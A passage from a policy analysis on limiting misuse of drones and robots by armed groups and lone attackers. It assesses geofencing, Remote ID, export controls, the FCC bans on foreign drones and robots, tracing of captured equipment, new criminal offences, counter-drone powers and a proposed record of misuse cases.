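Geofencing software warns users, or stops them, when they try to operate a product in listed areas. A drone compares its satellite position with a stored list of coordinates. DJI (2025) says it introduced geofencing in 2013, when there were few drone rules, as a voluntary feature to keep customers from accidentally flying into restricted airspace. In early 2015 it added a zone reaching 15 miles around Washington where the motors would not start. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2015), in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, compared geofencing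 to the software that limits what people can do with films and music they have bought, and predicted that it would fail in the same ways.

At the end of February 2017, DJI added no-fly zones in Iraq and Syria. Vice News' *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons* says the zones covered "large swaths" of the two countries, while iHLS's *The Cost of Limiting Drone’s Traveling Abilities* says they covered nearly all of both.

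The zones applied to the right product, because the Islamic State mostly flew DJI's quadcopters and DJI had 70 percent of the consumer market in 2015 (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2016). But there is little sign that the zones stopped the bombing, which peaked that spring, after they were introduced. Rassler reports that in June a soldier fighting the group near Raqqa told French journalists that drones had bombed his side three times that morning and would do so 15 or 16 times by evening. The attacks had almost ended by September, but air strikes and the loss of Mosul could account for that. There might have been more attacks without the zones, but nobody has measured this.

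The group also had substitutes, since it already built some of its own aircraft and could buy other makes. Rassler relays a report that it kept flying commercial drones over Mosul after the coalition tried to cover the whole city with a no-fly zone, though he was not sure how well its methods worked. Because the group had engineers and several suppliers, switching would probably have taken weeks.

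DJI did not promise more than this. A company spokesman told Vice that the goal had never been "to get into an arms race" with people who wanted to misuse its drones. The no-fly zones also hindered honest users. Journalists in Iraq or Syria could ask DJI to unlock a zone, but staff reviewed each request by hand and could take several days to answer. The same system covered Tiananmen Square in Beijing, which shows how much control a manufacturer can have over where its customers fly and what they film.

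In late May 2017 DJI also announced that owners would have to log in to its website to activate their drones. An unactivated drone would send no live picture and could fly only 50 metres away and 30 metres up, whereas a Phantom 4 normally had a range of over three miles. These limits would have made it nearly useless in a battle. But a group with helpers abroad could have them log in, so the requirement is better at leaving a record for investigators than at keeping drones from such a group.

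DJI has since given up most of its enforced zones. It replaced them with warnings in Britain and several EU countries from January 2024, and in the United States from 13 January 2025. The company argued that the pilot is ultimately responsible and that governments now have their own maps, rules and ways to identify drones. It also said the system had always been an "educational – not an enforcement – tool", according to Newsshooter.

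Geofencing works best on careless pilots, because they aren't trying to get round it, but it did not stop all of them from breaking the rules. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the American aviation regulator, the FAA, recorded drone flights from November 2023 to November 2024, while enforced zones were still in use in the US. It found flights above the legal ceiling of 400 feet and a lot of activity near airports and heliports, though the researchers had deliberately put their sensors near airports. They expect the end of enforced zones to make such incursions more common. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that an unauthorised DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft around the time the US zones ended, but one collision can't show how many others the zones had prevented.

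Enforced zones only ever protected the places on the list, but they may also have been a serious obstacle to a lone attacker, who has one drone and no workshop. If so, DJI removed a protection against the people least able to find a substitute when it stopped enforcing the zones.

### Registration and Remote ID

In December 2015, the US issued a rule on registering small drones. Three years later, Congress ordered an independent assessment of whether owners were complying and whether the rule was effective, according to the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft*.

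At the end of 2020 the FAA added Remote ID, a kind of number plate that a drone broadcasts by radio. The signal contains an identifier, the drone's position, altitude and speed, and the position of either the controller or the take-off point. Most phones within range can pick it up, but only the FAA and officials it authorises can look up the owner.

These controls don't stop anyone from flying, so they deny an organised group nothing, and the FAA has no authority in Mosul or northern Mali anyway. What matters is whether they help the police find people, and the results so far are modest:

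- By mid-April 2025, 50 percent of drones registered for commercial and other non-recreational flying had Remote ID, but only 31 percent of recreational registrations did. Neither figure includes people who never registered.
- Sensors pick up the signal from about ten miles away at most, and ASSURE found no single network that joins the sensors together. Flights typically last less than 35 minutes, which leaves the police little time to reach the pilot.
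- When GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report from the US government's auditors, examined the scheme, local police forces knew little about it. The FAA has since built a tool for looking up owners, but in early 2026 the auditors were still waiting for news of an app that the Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish the previous August.

Remote ID works best on careless pilots, who are usually standing near the controller and have no reason to hide. It could help the police catch a lone attacker who practises beforehand and attracts attention. But a registration rule is unlikely to deter someone who has decided to commit a much more serious crime, and many home-built and FPV drones don't broadcast at all.

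The main drawback is that pilots lose privacy, since strangers nearby can see where they are. The FAA originally wanted drones to send their data over the internet as well, which would have made them easier to follow from a distance, but it dropped this after public objections and technical problems. Owners of older drones have to add a broadcasting module or fly only at approved sites.

### Export controls and limits on sales

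Governments designed their main export controls for missiles and military aircraft. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among exporting states, is strictest on missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Consumer drones were far below that limit. A Phantom could carry little more than a camera and fly several kilometres, so the Islamic State could buy consumer drones without anyone breaking an export rule.

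A lower limit would have covered the drones that non-state actors used, but also the same drones sold to everyone else. Exporters would have needed a licence to sell a quadcopter to a wedding photographer, and officials would have had to find a few suspicious orders among an enormous number of ordinary ones.

In 2023 China, where most consumer drones come from, began to require export licences for some more capable drones and parts, and prohibited exports of other civilian drones for military use. Yet Ukraine kept acquiring FPV drones in huge numbers, and armed drone attacks in Colombia and the Sahel grew rapidly. The rules may have raised prices or slowed deliveries, but they didn't make drones scarce.

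Parts are even harder to control than finished drones, because a motor or a battery has many uses. Rassler describes an investigation of the components in the Islamic State's improvised bombs, which involved 50 companies in 20 countries. Most of the components appear to have reached the group lawfully through small businesses in Iraq or nearby countries such as Turkey. An export rule applies to the first sale across a border, but an armed group may buy the part from a small shop two or three owners later.

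A narrower limit on sales might have worked better. The Islamic State's purchasing network had parcels sent to a Turkish town near the Syrian border, so sellers could have agreed to hold large orders for a few such places until somebody checked them. The group would have had to find new routes, which might have shrunk its fleet for a few weeks. The checks would have inconvenienced farmers and film-makers in one region instead of all over the world. Rassler recommends more work of this kind, and notes that the US had publicised its spending on defences against drones but not its spending on interrupting their supply.

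Checks on large orders do nothing about a lone attacker, because one person buying one drone looks exactly like any other customer.

### The American ban on new foreign drones

In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned new models of foreign-made drones and critical drone parts. The FCC regulates telecommunications, but it can keep these products out because most wireless devices need its approval before anyone can import or sell them in the US.

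The FCC (2025) mentioned criminals, terrorists and the upcoming football World Cup when it announced the ban. It also wanted to build up American drone manufacturing and prevent foreign surveillance. But people could keep flying the drones they had, and shops could keep selling already approved models. An attacker who wanted a drone for the World Cup could therefore have bought the same model as the year before.

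If the ban lasts long enough for old models to disappear, it will affect most of the American market. DJI made more than 96 percent of the drones that sensors detected in another study for the FAA, according to DroneXL (2026), though the sensors missed aircraft that don't broadcast. Lone attackers and careless pilots in the US could still buy and fly American drones. The ban has no direct effect on groups that buy their drones in Mexico, Colombia or West Africa.

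In July 2026 the FCC asked for comments on two proposals that would go further and stop sales of drones that already had approval (Akin Gump, 2026). One concerns "military-grade" drones and would be the first of these restrictions to depend on what a drone can do instead of where it comes from, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Extends Trusted-Drone Exemptions, Opens Path to Broader Import Bans*. A limit based on ability is a better way to single out dangerous machines, but the proposed definition includes any drone weighing 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more, and most armed groups have done their damage with much smaller ones.

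Public agencies in American states have already lost the use of drones under other federal restrictions. *White Paper Impacts Federal Restrictions On State UAS Programs* reports that Wisconsin grounded its whole fleet, Colorado grounded 16 drones and had five small ones left, and Alabama expected to pay between $15,000 and $30,000 for each replacement.

### The July 2026 ban on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) used the same power against "advanced robotic devices" made abroad. The category covers mobile machines, including humanoids and four-legged robots. It depends on where a robot is made, so it also includes robots that American companies build overseas, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains. The definition, which Fenwick (2026) reproduces, doesn't seem to include a robot arm fixed to a table, although most open robot models control arms.

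The FCC acted on the findings of security agencies that the White House had convened. The agencies worried that the US would depend on foreign suppliers, that a foreign government could use the robots to spy on Americans, and that hackers could hijack the robots. The notice does not mention terrorism, which makes sense because a hidden channel in other people's robots might be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, but an armed group gains little from one in a robot it owns.

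Some evidence supports the security worry. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes two known weaknesses in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. One was an undisclosed remote connection in a robot dog, which people later found running on networks at MIT and three other universities. The other was a wireless flaw that could let an attacker take full control of several models and spread the attack from one robot to the next.

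The ban has large exceptions. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), it applies only to new models. Companies can keep importing and selling robots that already have approval, owners can keep theirs, and federal agencies can buy any model they choose. The Department of War can also exempt a robot if it finds that the robot poses no unacceptable risk. Makers may send software updates to approved robots until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. If the FCC let that permission lapse, nobody could repair newly discovered flaws in those robots, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.

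Analysts who spoke to AP treated the decision mainly as a matter of trade. One at Morningstar said it would protect American developers from cheaper competitors but do little to slow China, which has a big manufacturing base and other export markets. An Omdia analyst thought it could disrupt joint work between the two countries. Nvidia, for instance, had just presented a humanoid design, with a body from Unitree, for other developers to build on. Ma (2026), in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, reports that Unitree warned investors its future models might not get into the US, but said its main existing products still had approval. That article, from a Chinese state newspaper, also quotes analysts who expect the ban to slow American research. These analysts have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but their worry is reasonable because the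 universities in the security reports were using Unitree's robots.

The ban would do very little to control non-state actors. No armed group is known to have attacked anyone with a robot of this kind. A group that wanted to attack with one could buy it outside the US, and a lone attacker inside the US could still buy an older model. This is not a criticism of the FCC, which did not present the ban as a defence against terrorism.

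### What makers could build in

Manufacturers could also put controls inside the robot. The companies that made the 2022 pledge against arming robots promised to look into such features, and the history of consumer drones gives some idea of how they would work.

A robot could carry a permanent serial number and broadcast it, as drones do. Serial numbers helped investigators trace some of the Islamic State's drones, but only after the group had used them. If a robot knocked somebody over on a pavement, the signal would quickly lead the police to a careless owner, but it would not stop an armed group from using robots. If the robot were in a home, anyone passing by with a phone could detect the signal and learn that there was an expensive machine inside.

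**Remote disabling** would let the maker switch off a stolen or misused robot. This could stop a lone attacker if somebody raised the alarm in time and the robot was connected. Organised groups would have time to look for a robot without the feature. The biggest drawback is that anyone who broke into the maker's system could switch off all its robots at once, including those in hospitals and warehouses. American officials banned foreign robots partly because outsiders might take them over, and remote disabling would give the maker a limited form of that control.

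**Usage logs** would record the robot's instructions and movements. After an accident, investigators could use them to determine whether the owner, the model or the machine was at fault, which would also help honest owners. Logs are less likely to deter an attacker who expects to die or escape. Keeping them on the robot best protects the owner's privacy, but investigators may then lose them if the robot is lost or destroyed. Sending them to the manufacturer would give the company a detailed record of the owner's home life.

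**Signed software** is the strictest of these controls. The maker digitally signs its software, and the robot runs only software with that signature. A buyer could then not install an open model on the robot, which might stop a lone attacker without much technical skill. An organised group would have to choose another machine or replace the robot's electronics. Replacing them would probably take longer than it did with drones, because making a humanoid walk is harder than keeping a quadcopter level.

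Locked robots would also hinder researchers and students who want to install open models. A laboratory would need the maker's permission to test its own software, and outside experts would find it harder to look for flaws like the ones in Unitree's products. Owners might be unable to fit a cheaper camera or have the robot repaired locally. If the company closed, nobody could sign updates, so owners would stop getting them, as the users of BLHeli_32 did.

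A maker could lock only the part of the software that limits speed and force, and leave owners free to install any model on top. This would prevent many accidents and do much less harm to research than locking all the software. But the robot would still carry out a harmful plan within those limits, so the lock mainly protects people from carelessness.

### How the robot market differs

Built-in controls work best when a few companies make the product and nobody can easily build or buy another. Humanoids and robot dogs are in a better position than consumer drones on most of these points:

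| | Consumer drones | Humanoids and robot dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | DJI had 70 percent of the market in 2015 | Two Chinese companies shipped at least two-thirds of humanoids in 2025 |
| Building one from parts | Volunteers with little training can do it | Needs engineers and a lot of testing |
| Price | Less than $1,000 for a Phantom 3 in 2016 | About $5,900 for Unitree's cheapest humanoid at its launch in 2025 |
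| Number in use | More than 870,000 US registrations in April 2025 | About 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 |

The number of manufacturers matters less than whether people can build the machine themselves. DJI's software changes reached most of the consumer drone market but couldn't stop the Islamic State, because people could build drones from parts. A humanoid has dozens of motorised joints that have to work together, so a group that couldn't buy one would find it very hard to make one. A control that Unitree and AGIBOT both adopted could therefore be much more effective than geofencing was. But both companies are in China, and an American rule can only keep their robots out of the US. It can't make them add the control to robots they sell elsewhere.

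The price of robots helps limit misuse for now. A group can afford to lose a $500 drone every day, but most would have to think carefully about losing a robot that costs ten times as much. The Morningstar analyst says Chinese makers are increasing production and cutting costs faster than most competitors, so this barrier is likely to get lower.

The second-hand market for humanoids is also small. Controls on new drones came too late to affect the huge number that people already owned, any of which could be resold without the manufacturer knowing. The US figure in the table understates that number, because a hobbyist can fly several drones under one registration. So few humanoids exist that makers could still build in a control before most of the eventual supply is sold. In a few years the first owners will be replacing their robots, and it will be much harder to add controls to the old ones.

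These advantages don't apply to every robot. Hobbyists already build their own robot arms, and small wheeled robots are even easier to make. More importantly, an armed group that can't get a humanoid can use a consumer drone instead. The controls could therefore keep all humanoids from armed groups and still prevent very few attacks.

### Small onboard computers

A robot that must work offline needs an onboard computer that can run its model. Only a few companies make the most suitable boards, so the boards seem like a good target for controls.

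The American-made module in Russia's Lancet attack drone is a reason to doubt that hardware controls would have made a difference. The US restricts exports of such technology to Russia, but the modules are small and pass through distributors who sell to thousands of customers. An armed group would need far fewer of them than the Russian arms industry does. The same modules go into factory cameras, farm machines, medical equipment and student projects, so requiring a licence for every sale would burden many people who have nothing to do with weapons.

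A limit based on computing power would not last long either. Phones and laptops keep getting faster, and developers keep finding ways to run useful models with less computing power. A limit strict enough to exclude a model with 1 billion parameters would soon cover most people's phones.

The control would also affect almost nothing that armed groups do now, because their pilots steer the drones themselves. If that changes, distributors could at least question large orders bound for a war zone, with little burden on other customers. But a group equipping ten machines would need no more boards than a university robotics class, so the size of its order would not stand out.

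## What can be done once models and parts are in circulation?

A purchase that attracts no attention at the time can still help investigators later. If soldiers capture the equipment, its serial number may lead to the shop that sold it, and sometimes to the buyer.

### Tracing captured equipment

Conflict Armament Research's *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes* (2020) explains how tracing works. Field teams photograph captured items, note the place and date, and interview the forces that hold them. For a selection of items, they ask the manufacturer who bought the unit with that serial number. The buyer is often a distributor, so they ask it the same question, and continue down the chain until someone has no record or won't answer. They compare the answers with customs papers, court files and company registers.

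Tracing has had limited success with the Islamic State's drones. Investigators documented 28 quadcopters recovered by Iraqi forces, and traced seven to distributors in Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan. (Rassler's figure of nine traced drones comes from earlier work by the investigators' organisation, and the two samples probably overlap.) None of the seven trails reached the group. In August 2016, the Singapore distributor sold one of the drones to a company in Dubai, in a batch of 150. The Dubai company said it sold its drones singly, for cash, through a small electronics shop, and had kept no list of buyers or serial numbers. In another case, a Lebanese distributor's records listed an Iraqi IT company as the buyer, but the company denied buying the drone.

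If shops had been required to record serial numbers, the Dubai trail would have gone one step further. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research, found that ten of the 21 governments that answered its questionnaire had such a rule. A buyer could still give a false name or resell the drone, and every honest customer would have to show identification.

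Tracing has done better at revealing connections between sellers who knew nothing of one another. Siful Haque Sujan's network had parcels sent to a mobile phone shop in Sanliurfa. Conflict Armament Research found that the same shop had placed a single order with an Istanbul distributor for six tonnes of an industrial material that the Islamic State used in explosives. The distributor hadn't recorded batch numbers, so nobody can prove that the drums of the material found in Iraq came from that order. The investigators found no evidence that the shop knew whom it was supplying, and one of the brothers who ran it denied ever selling to the group.

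The organisation concludes that companies and police might have interrupted the group's supplies, particularly in 2015, if they had spotted such junctions earlier. That may be too hopeful, because Turkish police arrested the shop's owner and six other men in July 2015, after four months of surveillance, and the bombing campaign still began the following year. Careful tracing can also protect people from wrongful sanctions. In 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned two men for supplying the Islamic State, but family and company records collected by the organisation suggest that the Treasury had confused them with relatives of the same names.

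Tracing parts has produced its clearest results with drones supplied by states. In July 2023 Conflict Armament Research named an Iranian company that made parts for drones Russia was using in Ukraine. The company was not then on any UN, EU or US sanctions list. According to FlightGlobal, Conflict Armament Research had recognised Iranian drones in Ukraine by comparing their parts and markings with ones it had documented in the Middle East since 2017. Its *Publications* page lists a 2026 study of more than 800 missile and drone components from Red Sea seizures, with evidence that Iran was still supplying the Houthis. Groups that buy from the same shops as hobbyists leave far fewer distinctive traces than a state's factories do.

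Someone also has to examine the drones that soldiers bring back, but only six of the 21 governments could recover physical, biometric and digital evidence from a drone, and five could recover none of the three.

Investigators could trace a captured robot in the same way, probably more easily than a drone, because makers have sold so few humanoids. The model inside it would be harder to trace, because everyone who downloads an open model gets the same file. An intact onboard computer might show which model a group started from, but not who downloaded it.

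### What the hosts of a model can see

The operators of a website that offers models for download can see which files people download and, if the site requires accounts, which accounts download them. They can also inspect what users upload, including altered models, but they can't see what people do with a model after downloading it.

A company that runs a robot model on its own servers is much better placed to detect misuse than one that only rents out computers. It receives the instructions and camera images and produces the movements, so it could notice a customer rehearsing something violent and close the account. A company that rents out computers knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it normally doesn't look at the files, so fine-tuning for a dangerous purpose looks much like fine-tuning for a kitchen robot.

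Fishman wants hosting companies to build teams of analysts like those at the leading AI labs, and thinks the hosts' current efforts are less mature than the labs'. His company sells such services. He expects monitoring to make repeated experiments harder for an armed group, but not to stop a group that runs the model on its own machines.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, five of whom are planning violence. A system that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will produce four real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Someone then has to review them, which for household robots means watching video from inside people's homes.

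Monitoring will also catch less misuse in robotics than it does with chatbots, because so many robot models can run on the user's own computer or on the robot. If a group asks a chatbot for help troubleshooting its robot, the company that runs the chatbot may therefore be in the best position to detect the project.

### Would a new offence help?

Fishman also wants Congress to state explicitly that misusing AI for violence is a crime. Deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence would count as premeditation. Doing so for a designated foreign terrorist organisation would count as material support, the American offence of giving such a group money, equipment, services or other help. Using a model to target people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion, could lead to hate crime charges and longer sentences. The laws would not increase the liability of the original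 model's developer.

Existing law already covers most misuse of these models and parts. The offence of material support for terrorism includes providing training, services and expert advice, so fine-tuning a model for the Islamic State would almost certainly qualify. A related offence covers helping to prepare a terrorist attack even if no listed organisation is involved. Federal hate crime law applies to attacks with any dangerous weapon, and a prosecutor can use months of preparation as evidence of premeditation.

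Courts have also convicted people over unmanned aircraft before anyone was hurt, without needing a law about drones. Rezwan Ferdaus planned to attack the Pentagon and the US Capitol with remote-controlled planes, but his supposed accomplices were undercover FBI agents, and in 2012 he was sentenced to 17 years in prison. Mohamed Al Bared, the doctoral student who built a drone for the Islamic State, was sentenced to life in Britain in 2023 for preparing terrorist acts.

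The law is most likely to miss someone who fine-tunes a model for violence and posts it online without dealing with any group or knowing of any planned attack. Material-support law generally doesn't cover people who act independently of a listed organisation. Fishman's first proposal might not cover this person either, since prosecutors normally prove premeditation as part of another crime, such as murder. Congress would need to create a separate offence of altering or sharing a model with the intent that someone use it in a violent crime. American law has a comparable rule for instructions on making explosives. The intent requirement would matter a great deal, because safety researchers deliberately fine-tune models to behave badly, and a company that makes drones for Ukraine might do so too.

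Such a law would do little to stop a militant in Mali or an attacker who expects to die. It could deter a helper with a career to lose. It could also let police step in before an attack, but only if they found out what someone was doing on a private computer. Exempting the original developer protects people who publish models for ordinary kitchen robots, but it also gives careless developers no new reason to be careful. Some customers of Fishman's company are AI developers, who stand to benefit from the exemption he proposes.

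### Safety law for robots

Product safety rules apply before the user has done anything. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews the American, EU and British rules that might apply to AI systems acting in the physical world. Most were written for self-driving cars, ordinary drones or factory machines. EU drone rules, for example, require a remote pilot who takes responsibility for each flight. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company answerable while a car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues consider this a helpful precedent, but the act could build on an existing approval system for cars, which home-care robots lack.

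They find four main gaps in safety law:

- **Certification.** No regulator is clearly in charge of a robot that moves between homes, shops and schools, and laboratories that test locks and materials can't be expected to judge its behaviour.
- **Testing.** Few reliable tests exist, and no law requires robots to pass them across the full range of risks.
- **Monitoring after sale.** The EU's Machinery Regulation requires some safety data to be kept for a year, while its AI Act says at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, though a maker that keeps everything for a year would satisfy both.
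- **Liability.** If an owner puts a new model on an old robot and it injures someone, it is unclear whether the owner, the model's developer or the robot's maker should pay.

By early December 2026 the EU had made progress mainly on liability. New product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December, treat software as a product. They exempt free open-source software developed outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a robot it sells can still be liable. Certification has moved more slowly. The Machinery Regulation doesn't apply until January 2027. An amendment in force since July has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The American ban on new foreign robots doesn't make up for the lack of testing.

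Perlo and colleagues focus mostly on civilian uses, and better certification would mainly prevent accidents. It could also hinder a lone attacker who buys a commercial robot, if the tests checked how easily someone could prompt the robot to hurt people. It would not stop a group that installs its own model on its own robot, because that group never has to apply for a certificate.

### Who may stop a drone?

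Defenders can protect likely targets without knowing who built a drone or what software it runs. Fishman recommends that these places start preparing now. In peacetime, however, the law may limit who can act against a drone.

American federal law treats drones as aircraft, so a police officer who brings one down could be committing a serious crime. Until late 2025, only a few federal departments were exempt, and their teams could cover only a small share of public events. The National Football League counted 2,845 drone flights into restricted airspace over its games in 2023.

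In December 2025 Congress extended the exemption to state and local police and prison authorities through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law. They may now act against a drone that poses a credible threat, if their officers have completed federal training and use approved equipment. Stadium owners and power companies still may not do so. Congress also provided $500 million in grants, half for the states hosting the 2026 football World Cup and the Washington area. Other countries have been moving the same way. In October 2025, days after drone sightings had closed Munich airport, Germany's cabinet backed powers for the federal police to shoot down drones.

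Counter-drone equipment is only part of the cost of defence. When INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 systems at Oslo airport in 2021, they concluded that each might need constant or regular adjustment to suit its site, which means paying trained staff. Intervening also carries risks, because most stray drones belong to careless hobbyists, and stopping one over a crowd can be more dangerous than leaving it alone. UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research describe how one East Asian country gave up its military rule of "detect, track and defeat" for this reason. Its officers now use a short checklist, under which they watch a seemingly harmless drone for 20 minutes but alert the police or the army at once if it looks dangerous.

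Wider police powers to stop drones are most useful against careless pilots and lone attackers in countries at peace. An army fighting JNIM or a Colombian guerrilla group is more likely to lack equipment and training than legal authority. Ground robots may not require new powers, because they aren't aircraft and police can already stop one on a pavement under their ordinary powers.

### A record of misuse

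Better evidence would make arguments about all these measures easier to settle. Righetti and Boulanin propose a record of misuse cases and suggest that it be kept by the committee on responsible research at the IEEE's robotics society, a professional body for engineers. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known record devoted to robots. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from all kinds of AI, but it depends heavily on what journalists notice.

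There are plenty of records of drone use, which can be useful but also unreliable. Small Wars Journal reports that NCITE's list of cartel drone attacks shows them spreading from central Mexico towards the American border, which is useful to anyone deciding where to put equipment. For Colombia, however, The Guardian had to give two totals for 2025, one more than twice the other.

Of the 21 governments that answered the UN questionnaire, 14 had a national database of drone incidents, and all 14 recorded who was responsible, the type of drone, the target and the damage. Only one mentioned recording a group's motives and capabilities, such as its access to money and equipment. INTERPOL offers a standard form with 27 fields, but using it is voluntary. The World Customs Organization has separate trade codes for drones, yet in 2023 governments weren't reporting their drone seizures to it.

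A record for robots would have to cover the points that people disagree about now:

| Disagreement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Is AI steering the machine? | What the pilot did, what the software did, and whether anyone examined the hardware |
| Do open models make a difference? | Which model the group used, how it got it, and what else it could have used |
| Do people learn more from files or from each other? | Where the members learned, and how long they prepared |
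| How often do attempts fail? | Failed and abandoned attempts, as well as attacks |
| Why do totals differ? | A shared definition, and a separate entry with sources for every event |

*The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, open-source knowledge, loose networks for sharing that knowledge, and improvised production. If researchers recorded the same factors for groups that started using drones late, such as ISWAP, they could test whether any of them explains the difference.

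Every entry should also include a rating of the evidence, and "unknown" has to be an acceptable answer. Otherwise a propaganda video or an unsupported claim about AI-powered drones would count as much as a laboratory examination. The public version should leave out technical details that could help someone repeat an attack, though vetted investigators could hold them. Volunteers at an engineering society can't visit battlefields, so they would need help from organisations that do.

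The record should also include negative findings, such as a captured drone in which investigators found only ordinary flight software, because an empty list means very little unless people know how many machines investigators have checked.
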